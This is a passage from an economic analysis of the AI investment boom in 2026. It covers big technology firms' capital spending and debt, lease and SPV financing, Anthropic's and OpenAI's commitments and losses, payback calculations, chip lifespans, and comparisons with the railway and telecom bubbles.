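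However, the adjusted test also found explosive prices in several chip companies. One possible reason is that their profits grew explosively. Another is that those profits are temporary. During a shortage, customers may order more chips than they need, and a few large buyers account for much of the demand. A share can then look cheap relative to this year's earnings but still be overpriced because earnings are about to fall.

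Large cloud firms have other profits, but they may keep building data centres to avoid losing customers to each other, and may earn a poor return on that spending. Laboratories depend far more on distant profits, as Anthropic's valuation shows, and could lose them if rival models become good enough for most customers.

Start-ups that build products on other companies' models vary the most. Some will become hard to replace in their customers' daily work, while others offer little that a competitor couldn't copy. Their valuations come from occasional funding rounds, in which the most optimistic investors set the price and pessimists have no practical way to bet against it. Behavioural accounts predict overpricing under these conditions, but economists can't check for it with tests for explosive prices, because start-ups have no daily share price.

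## What technology firms are spending and how they pay for it

AI companies report their current spending in their accounts, while estimates of their value depend on guesses about the 2030s. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). All four covered their capital expenditure with cash from their own businesses in 2025, but only Microsoft did so in the third quarter of 2026.

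### Capital expenditure since 2023

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 are rounded calendar-year totals from company accounts, and the last column gives the companies' October forecasts. The companies treat some leases differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
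| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| All four | 154 | 250 | 413 | 720–740 |

Spending rose by a little over 60% in both 2024 and 2025, and the forecasts imply a rise of about 77% in 2026. In January the four planned to spend a total of about $640 billion. They had raised that figure by the summer and have barely changed it since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, includes as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which owns xAI, for a total of up to $828 billion.

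The companies have mostly described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026) gives a figure of $300 billion for Alphabet, but the company has promised details only with its fourth-quarter results. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars together in 2027, which would be a rise of about 37%, half the growth rate of 2026.

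In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computing equipment. He forecasts that American projects will take $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. This would be 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took, but companies can still cancel much of it.

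Most of the spending is on equipment that wears out quickly. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. Sterling reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending that quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips. Railway companies that overbuilt could wait decades for traffic, but if demand for AI arrives five years late, most of today's servers will be near the end of their planned lives.

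### From cash to debt

Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter and minus $9.1 billion in the third. In the third quarter its businesses brought in $42.3 billion of cash and it spent $51.4 billion, or 121% of that, on capex, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It would have nearly broken even that quarter without two unusual outlays, a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion for inventory. But its forecast implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, so it would probably fall short by more than $10 billion even without a fine.

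Amazon's gap was much larger, at about $35 billion. In the same quarter it generated $42.4 billion and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (2026). Meta also had negative free cash flow. Over twelve months the four companies together still had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

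Their capex over those twelve months was roughly $640 billion, or about nine tenths of their operating cash flow. Forecasts for the whole of 2026 are a little worse. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports an estimate from Arete Research, a London firm that analyses technology shares. Van Nieuwerburgh includes Oracle, which also builds data centres for AI companies, and expects the five companies' capex to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reports one projection of the shortfall, $93.4 billion. If capex is about $800 billion, the companies would be spending roughly 113% of their operating cash flow.

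Bond investors have supplied much of the difference. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX issued $17 billion of new bonds in 2024, $108 billion in 2025, and $244 billion by mid-July 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal count reported by Xu Chao (2026) in Wallstreetcn. Dina (2026), in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*, instead counts the debt of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which had doubled by July. Moltzen's figure of more than $680 billion by October covers debt issued for the whole build-out, including by smaller data-centre companies.

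The companies can easily afford the interest. At an illustrative rate of 5%, debt of $350 billion costs $17.5 billion a year, about 3% of the roughly $600 billion that the largest spenders generate from operations. Investors are more worried about how many bonds the companies have yet to sell. In one week in July, the extra yield they demand on Alphabet's ten-year bonds rose by 0.12 percentage points and on Meta's by 0.16, while the average for good-quality bonds rose by 0.02. These are small movements, but Amazon had to pay more than usual to sell $25 billion of bonds.

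Companies are also selling shares, which raises money they never have to repay. Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion this way, including $10 billion from Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it also sold $28.7 billion of bonds and bought back no shares.

Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* points out that lenders are relying on the companies' operating cash flow rising from $600 billion to $2 trillion. If cash flow only doubled, lenders would probably still get their money back, because the companies could stop building and use the cash to repay them. Shareholders would do much worse, because the price they paid for their shares assumed the growth.

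### Leases and special-purpose vehicles

A company can also lease a data centre instead of buying it. Under American accounting rules, a lease generally becomes a liability on the tenant's balance sheet only when it starts. If a company signs a lease today on a building that opens in 2029, the lease appears only in the notes to the accounts until then. Moltzen cites a Federal Reserve count of more than $3 trillion in leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt.

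The landlord is often a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that investors create for a single transaction. It borrows money, builds or buys the data centre, and repays its lenders from the rent. In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build Hyperion, its huge data centre in Louisiana. According to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*, the project's SPV is called Beignet Investor. Columbia Business School puts the debt at roughly $27 billion.

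Fitzgerald reports that Meta will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of Hyperion and a similar project in Texas, and will start renting Hyperion in 2029 and the Texas site in 2028. To persuade investors to accept a first lease of only four years at Hyperion, Meta guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves during the first 16 years. Meta has therefore kept much of the risk of a fall in demand, although someone else owes most of the debt.

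Suppose an SPV builds a $10 billion campus with $9 billion of debt and $1 billion from its owners. If the campus loses 30% of its value and the tenant leaves, the owners lose everything and the lenders are $2 billion short. If the tenant had borrowed the $9 billion itself, the lenders could have claimed repayment from all of its businesses. With an SPV, they can claim only the campus, the rent still due and any guarantee. The buildings can therefore be highly leveraged while the tenant's own debt looks low, which is one of Van Nieuwerburgh's main concerns.

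Investors now finance chips in the same way, although chips lose value much faster than buildings. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created an SPV to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing, according to Chicago Booth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* explains how the deal works. The SPV borrows from investors, buys racks of Google-designed AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays off the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can take the racks. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, supports $30 billion of the debt, so investors accept a lower interest rate on that part. They lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which suggests at least some of them trust Anthropic to pay.

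### Promises to buy

AI laboratories own little of the equipment they use. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its landlords use those lease commitments to borrow money.

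By the 10 November version of its stock-market filing, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, most of them for computing. Earlier reports of about $518 billion are therefore out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the timing:

| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
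| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| After 2030, almost all by 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's bill is about equal to Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company needs to keep growing just to meet its contracts. At least $276.2 billion of the total is for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Anthropic owes that money whether or not it uses the computing power. According to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), payment falls due only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so late construction would delay the bills. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, according to the headline of Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

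Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must order computing power years before it knows how much it can sell. If it orders too little, customers will go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company plans for growth so slow that it expects to do worse only about one time in ten. This is sensible, but it depends on Anthropic's own estimate of the odds, and its obligations have grown enormously since then.

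OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. In November 2025 Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud. A few months later the company reportedly told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap between them suggests that the larger one included plans OpenAI could still change.

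Alphabet has promised more than either laboratory. At the end of September it had $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations, for a total of $1.08 trillion. The purchases include chips, servers, electricity and video rights, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Separately, Alphabet has guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and may have to pay if those companies' tenants stop paying.

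Customers have signed contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue with Alphabet, about half of what it has promised to spend. This comparison makes Alphabet look worse than it should, because the company also needs equipment for its search engine and other services, and customers rarely sign contracts as far ahead as a company orders power. Still, Anthropic alone accounts for more than a fifth of the contracted revenue if Alphabet includes all $121.3 billion of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google.

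### A circular deal, step by step

Google is also an investor in Anthropic and has agreed to put in up to $40 billion. Suppose it invests $10 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on Google's cloud. At Google Cloud's third-quarter operating margin of 36.2%, providing the computing would cost Google about $6.4 billion. Google would report $10 billion of revenue and $3.6 billion of operating profit. The investment isn't an expense, so it wouldn't reduce that profit.

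Google's cash, however, has fallen by $6.4 billion. It paid $10 billion to Anthropic, got $10 billion back and spent $6.4 billion providing the service. In effect, it has exchanged computing power for shares. If the shares are worth $10 billion, it has made a real profit of $3.6 billion. If they turn out to be worth $3 billion, it has lost $3.4 billion, but its cloud business will have reported the same revenue and profit. The loss appears later, as a fall in the value of Google's investments.

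Ordinary vendor finance, as when an aircraft manufacturer helps an airline pay for planes, can look similar at first. The supplier's money inflates its revenue to the extent that the customer would otherwise have bought less or paid a lower price. How much Google's revenue is inflated therefore depends on how much of Anthropic's spending is funded by others.

At present, Google and Amazon do not seem to be funding most of Anthropic's payments to them. Even if Anthropic spent the full $40 billion from Google on Google's services, this would cover only a third of its minimum payments there. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $25 billion, less than a quarter of the $110 billion that Anthropic must pay it. Anthropic also had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). For now, the arrangement looks more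 like vendor finance than invented demand. It would look much worse if Anthropic's sales stalled and Google had to invest more to keep the payments coming.

The arrangement between Nvidia and CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia's chips, is more worrying. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, bought $2 billion of its shares in January and has agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of its unsold capacity through early 2032. In one recent quarter, CoreWeave had revenue of $2.6 billion and lost $49 million before paying $640 million of interest, according to figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (2026). If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips to CoreWeave and its other customers, lose money on its CoreWeave shares and have to pay for CoreWeave's unsold capacity. But the sums are small for Nvidia, whose revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest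 quarter.

Nobody can say how much of the industry's revenue comes from deals like these. Chicago Booth considers supplier financing one of the least transparent parts of the market and says it cannot be measured reliably.

### Venture funding and Chinese companies

Venture investors put roughly $200 billion into AI start-ups in 2025, about half as much as the four big companies spent on capex. The two sums overlap, because laboratories pass much of their funding on to cloud companies, which use it to help pay for data centres. The risk of venture funding falls mainly on the investors, who lose at most what they put in and are owed nothing if the start-up fails. But if the start-up has used the money to sign a fifteen-year lease, its failure also hurts the landlord and the landlord's lenders.

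Chinese companies have committed far less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of the biggest spenders in China, promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI. Amazon spent about 50% more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. American export controls have limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so their lower spending doesn't show that they expect less from AI. They will have less to write off if demand disappoints, but Chinese technology shares still fell steeply this autumn.

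### The case for the spending

The companies' main defence is that customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. Amazon says its cloud is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, said Alphabet's problem was how to pay for its spending, not a lack of demand.

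This is strong evidence that the data centres are not standing empty. A company building ahead of demand would normally have to cut prices to fill its capacity, but Google Cloud's margin has widened. It is weaker evidence about demand in 2030, because some of the largest customers are laboratories that are counting on rapid growth. If they have ordered too much, the cloud companies will look sold out until the orders shrink.

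Most of the big spenders are very profitable. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year, and Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in the third quarter. They could survive a large mistake, unlike many of the telecommunications companies that overbuilt in the 1990s. Meta's spending has produced less so far. Meta says that its Muse models are expensive to run, and that it is relying on much higher revenue and a more than tenfold gain in cost efficiency over the next year to make them profitable.

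Today's profits also leave out most of the cost of new equipment. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter, but it deducted only $8.4 billion for depreciation. If it kept spending at that rate, with about $33 billion a quarter going to servers that last six years, depreciation on servers alone would rise to $33 billion a quarter by the early 2030s. That is about four fifths of Alphabet's third-quarter operating profit.

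## Whether revenue can repay the spending

As depreciation takes a growing share of these companies' profits, their revenue has to grow too. For the spending to pay off, four things have to be true:

1. Chips and buildings keep earning for long enough to repay what they cost.
2. Their owners keep a large part of each dollar of revenue after paying for electricity, staff and repairs.
3. Revenue grows quickly enough to fill the new capacity while it is still worth renting.
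4. Lenders and shareholders keep supplying money until that revenue arrives.

### The payback calculation

The calculation is the same as for a loan with equal yearly payments. If a company spends *K* on equipment that earns for *n* years, and its investors want a return of *r* a year, the equipment has to bring in this much cash each year:

*A* = *K* *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

The four largest spenders expect to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. With *r* at 10% and *n* at five years, *A*, the cash they need each year after running costs, is about $195 billion. If running costs take half of revenue (a 50% margin before depreciation), the companies need about $390 billion of additional revenue a year. With *n* at eight years, they need about $139 billion of cash a year, or $277 billion of revenue. The table gives the additional revenue needed per year, in billions of dollars, for other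 margins and lifetimes.

| Useful life | 30% margin | 50% margin | 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 992 | 595 | 425 |
| 5 years | 651 | 390 | 279 |
| 8 years | 462 | 277 | 198 |

The $390 billion is probably more than AI needs to bring in. Buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. If two thirds of the money buys equipment that lasts five years and the rest buys buildings that last twenty, the revenue needed falls to about $318 billion. Some of the spending also serves older businesses. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Google would need servers for search and YouTube even without language models. If a quarter of the money goes to such uses, the revenue needed from AI falls further, to about $240 billion a year.

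However, these figures each cover only one year's spending. On the simple five-year assumptions, repaying the $413 billion spent in 2025 would take another $109 billion of cash a year, and repaying a trillion dollars spent in 2027 would take $264 billion a year. By 2028, repaying all three years' spending would require more than $1.1 trillion of annual revenue. If delays leave chips with a five-year life unused for the first year, the revenue needed to repay the 2026 spending rises from $390 billion to about $514 billion.

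Lenders' patience matters because some of the largest buyers of computing power spend far more than they earn. OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly 80% higher than forecast. Investors also worry that rising interest rates could make debt unaffordable for data-centre developers and for neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Raising the required return from 10% to 15% increases the five-year payment from $195 billion to $221 billion. This increase is smaller than the effect of losing a year or two of chip life, but a developer with thin profits and debts to refinance might not survive it.

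### How long chips keep earning

Companies assume different lifetimes for servers in their accounts. Alphabet and Microsoft use six years. In January 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was advancing so fast. That same month, Meta lengthened its own to five and a half years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Both companies were buying AI servers in huge numbers, so these lifetimes depend partly on managers' judgment.

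In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American housing before the 2008 crash, argued that two to three years was a more realistic lifespan for servers. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. A company that buys $300 billion of servers deducts $50 billion a year from its profits if it expects them to last six years, and $100 billion if it expects three. The choice doesn't change how much cash the company has spent, but it can make an investment that loses money look profitable for several years.

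A chip can also stop being worth running while it still works. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, and each does more work per unit of electricity than the last. Once the rent on an old chip no longer covers its running costs, the owner should switch it off. If a site's power supply is fixed, the owner may replace the chip even sooner, since a new one would earn more from the same electricity.

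Old chips have stayed useful for longer than Burry's figure implies. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, until 2025. In November 2025 Google reported that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully used, and CoreWeave said it had re-rented a batch of Nvidia's H100 chips, on sale since 2022, at about 95% of the original price. Google and CoreWeave both benefit when investors believe chips last.

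Rental prices are a better test because they reflect what customers will pay. Renting an H100 cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the hourly price on one-year contracts at about $1.70 in October 2025, and it rose to about $2.35 by March 2026, even though newer chips were on sale. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that the chip is rented out 80% of the time, and that it costs $3,000 a year to run. The table shows how long the chip would take to repay the $40,000 with a 10% return if the rental price stayed constant.

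| Rental price per hour | Cash per year after running costs | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $18,000 | 2.6 years |
| $2.00 | $11,000 | 4.7 years |
| $1.50 | $7,500 | 8.0 years |

Halving the rental price triples the time a chip takes to repay its cost. A six-year life is reasonable at $2 an hour, but at $1.50 the owner would earn only about 3.5% a year even if the chip ran perfectly for all six years.

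Most of the evidence that chips have long useful lives comes from a period of shortage, when customers took any chip they could get. The shortage may be easing. Around the start of December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. A few weeks of lower prices don't settle the dispute, but a continued decline could eventually prove Burry right.

### What the laboratories earn and lose

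Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Long Yue (2026), in Wallstreetcn. Rijo, citing the company's filing, reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and almost $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Quarterly revenue growth slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but growing 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

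The filing also shows a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times Anthropic's revenue, but an operating loss of only about $1.3 billion. Most of the difference is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. If an investor lends $1 billion on a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the shares triple in value, the company has to record a debt of $3 billion and a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid nobody. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. That is a real loss for them, but the charge doesn't show whether selling Claude is profitable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion.

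The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is more informative. Anthropic blames it mainly on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations and $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under long contracts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the operating margin without the donation charges and stock-based pay fell from 19% to 15%. Stock-based pay is a real expense, so excluding only the donation charges, the business roughly broke even or made a small profit. If long contracts had halved the price of the short-term computing, the margin would have been about 15 percentage points higher. This supports Anthropic's claim that margins will improve as its own data centres open, provided that customers keep them busy.

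OpenAI is much further from a profit. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, up almost 50% from the second quarter, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). Including it gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion, the Financial Times figure cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted loss fell from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, even as the total loss grew.

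OpenAI's own plan depends on several more years of outside money. A July presentation to investors put spending on computing and infrastructure through 2030 at $856 billion, up from a target of about $600 billion in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Bao Yilong (2026), in Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year, for a total of about $840 billion. OpenAI therefore expects to spend slightly more on computing over the five years than it receives from customers, before staff costs. It forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion for the period, and its cash use for 2026 is already worse than expected.

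The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, and has complained that Anthropic's method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. In 2025 the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar from these sales. If they still do, and half of Anthropic's sales go through them, counting only Anthropic's share would put its third-quarter revenue at about $15.6 billion. OpenAI's complaint is fair, but Anthropic would still be well ahead after this adjustment.

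### Cloud companies and Nvidia

The same dollar often counts as revenue at several companies. If a customer pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays Google $60 of that for computing power, and Google spends $30 of the $60 on chips, then Anthropic, Google and the chipmaker have combined revenue of $190, but the customer has paid only $100. Some of the money suppliers receive comes from investors instead of customers. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers.

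For the same reason, Nvidia's results are good evidence of how much other companies are spending, but not of whether the spending will pay off. Its revenue rose from $81.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, when net profit was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Almost all the revenue comes from data centres, and cloud companies and laboratories still have to earn that money back. If competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, future computing power would cost less, but the chips that cloud companies already own would also rent for less.

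Google Cloud has the strongest results so far. By Xinhua's figures, its quarterly revenue grew by 103% over the past year, adding $15.6 billion, or about $62 billion at an annual rate. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew by 48%. Alphabet's capital expenditure for 2025 was $91 billion, which by the method used above would need about $48 billion of revenue a year for five years. The growth in cloud revenue alone seems to cover that, and search revenue also rose by 12%. But some of the cloud growth came from selling complete systems of Google's own AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026), and these sales bring in revenue only once, while rentals can earn for years. Some of the growth also came from laboratories that investors are funding. It is less clear whether revenue will grow enough to repay the roughly $200 billion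 that Alphabet is spending in 2026.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales are a cleaner measure of what customers pay for language models, though they leave out the AI services that Google, Microsoft and others sell directly. In the third quarter, the two laboratories' combined revenue was running at about $108 billion a year. It would reach $390 billion in less than a year if it kept growing at 48% a quarter, in almost two years at 20%, and in more than three at 10%. The owners of the data centres would still receive less than $390 billion from the laboratories, which would need to keep some for their own staff and shareholders.

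### Whether customers profit

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it earns or saves them more than it costs. The best-known evidence that it doesn't comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), in which Challapally and colleagues in a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. They reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers at conferences. The sample was small and not random, and they judged success largely by whether users or executives remembered a marked, lasting effect.

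The 95% figure also misdescribes the report's own data. About 60% of organisations had looked at AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put a tool into successful use, so the failure rate among those that ran a pilot was 75%. For general chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had put one into use, a failure rate of 20%. These figures date from mid-2025, and the models of that time are now well out of date.

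Larger studies from 2026 are more useful, but their results are mixed. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by about 4%, with no sign of job losses. Firms that adopt AI tend to be better run anyway, so the researchers used adoption rates at similar American firms to separate the effect of AI from that of management. This method is better than asking executives for their impressions, but it works only if the American rates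 affect European firms solely through AI. Both studies mostly cover tools older than the agents that drove this year's revenue.

Payback depends heavily on whether the gain is 1.4% or 4%. The four countries in the executive survey together produce roughly $42 trillion a year, so a 1.4% gain would be worth about $590 billion. AI revenue of $390 billion would take two thirds of that, which is more than most customers would agree to pay. A 4% gain would be worth about $1.7 trillion, and AI companies would need less than a quarter of it. These shares are on the high side because customers in other countries pay too, but data centres built in future years will also need revenue.

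Customers' behaviour is more encouraging than the surveys. Rijo reports that by the end of September, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold, and that roughly 250 customers had spent more than $10 million over twelve months. Few companies would do this if they thought the product was useless. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of their total expenses. That leaves a lot of room for growth, but it also means that these companies can afford to experiment for a long time before anyone has to prove that the spending is worthwhile.

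### Falling prices and large customers

Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so the cuts and discounts explain very little of the slowdown. OpenAI has cut its prices more aggressively, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists those cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery. A company that halves its prices needs twice as much use to earn the same revenue, and must halve the cost of each answer to keep its margin.

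Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what laboratories can charge for work that a cheaper model does well enough. They threaten data centres less. If a business moves from Claude to a free Chinese model on a rented server, Anthropic loses the sale, but a cloud company still earns rent. The rent may be lower, because cheaper models often need less computing power per answer. Laboratories can defend their prices by staying ahead on difficult work, so their revenue depends more directly than a cloud company's on models continuing to improve.

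A few customers also account for much of Anthropic's revenue, though the company is becoming less dependent on any one of them. Two customers supplied 12% each in 2025, while the five largest together supplied about 25% in the first nine months of 2026. But many customers pay only for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments on top of the company's signed commitments. A 20% fall in revenue would cost Anthropic about $14 billion a year, more than its adjusted operating profit of about $10 billion, and it could not quickly cut its computing bill to match.

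Some of Anthropic's sales may be helping its competitors. The company says 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers breaking its rules. Fried reports that outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and using the answers to train another one. Anthropic could lose that revenue if it enforces its rules, but letting distillation continue would help train cheaper models that push its prices down.

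## What could end the boom and what a crash would do to AI progress

AI companies need investors to keep funding them until they earn enough revenue. Investors in Britain's railways in the 1840s and in American telecommunications in the late 1990s lost patience before that happened. Both technologies transformed the economy anyway, but much of the benefit went to people who hadn't paid to build the networks.

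### Railways and fibre-optic cable

British railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845. Parliament had to approve each new line, and in 1846 it approved about 4,500 miles, more than twice the length of the network in 1843. Investors usually paid a deposit of 5% or 10% for a new share and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. In October 1845 the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5% to 3%, and share prices, which had already begun to fall, dropped sharply.

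Railway companies spent the most after the panic. In 1847 they spent about £44 million, roughly 7% of British GDP, and demanded instalments from shareholders while the Bank of England's interest rate climbed to 8%. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value, and companies never built about a third of the approved lines. But the network had grown from about 2,000 miles to about 6,000, and trains still use many of the routes.

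American telecommunications companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in the five years after Congress opened the industry to competition in 1996. Many believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, when it was doubling about once a year. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from 4.75% in mid-1999 to 6.5% in May 2000. Bond investors then stopped lending to the newer companies, which couldn't finish their networks or repay their debts without new loans.

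The telecom industry lost about $2 trillion of market value. Shares in Lucent, an equipment maker that had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans, fell by 99%. In 2002, less than 5% of the new fibre was carrying traffic. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt with $12.4 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company bought a majority stake for $250 million. Broadband and online video providers later used fibre they had got very cheaply.

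The AI build-out may soon outpace that one, according to the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, as cited by Fan Zhijing (2026) in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The report adds that strong cash flow had reduced the largest cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until this year. Data centres are also nearly full today, unlike the fibre networks of 2002.

AI compares badly with both precedents in how long its equipment lasts. Suppose an asset should earn the same amount every year of its life, and its owner wants a 10% return. If demand arrives five years late and the asset earns nothing until then, the owner keeps this much of its original value:

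| Asset | Working life | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Railway line | 50 years | 62% |
| Fibre or data-centre building | 20 years | 55% |
| AI server | 6 years | 13% |

A data centre with two thirds of its cost in servers would keep about 27% of its value. Buyers who pick up cheap chips after a crash would also have less time to benefit than buyers of cheap fibre had, because fibre stayed useful for decades. But a surplus of chips would disappear within a few years if companies stopped ordering more, so the industry could recover sooner than telecommunications did.

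### What might set off a crash

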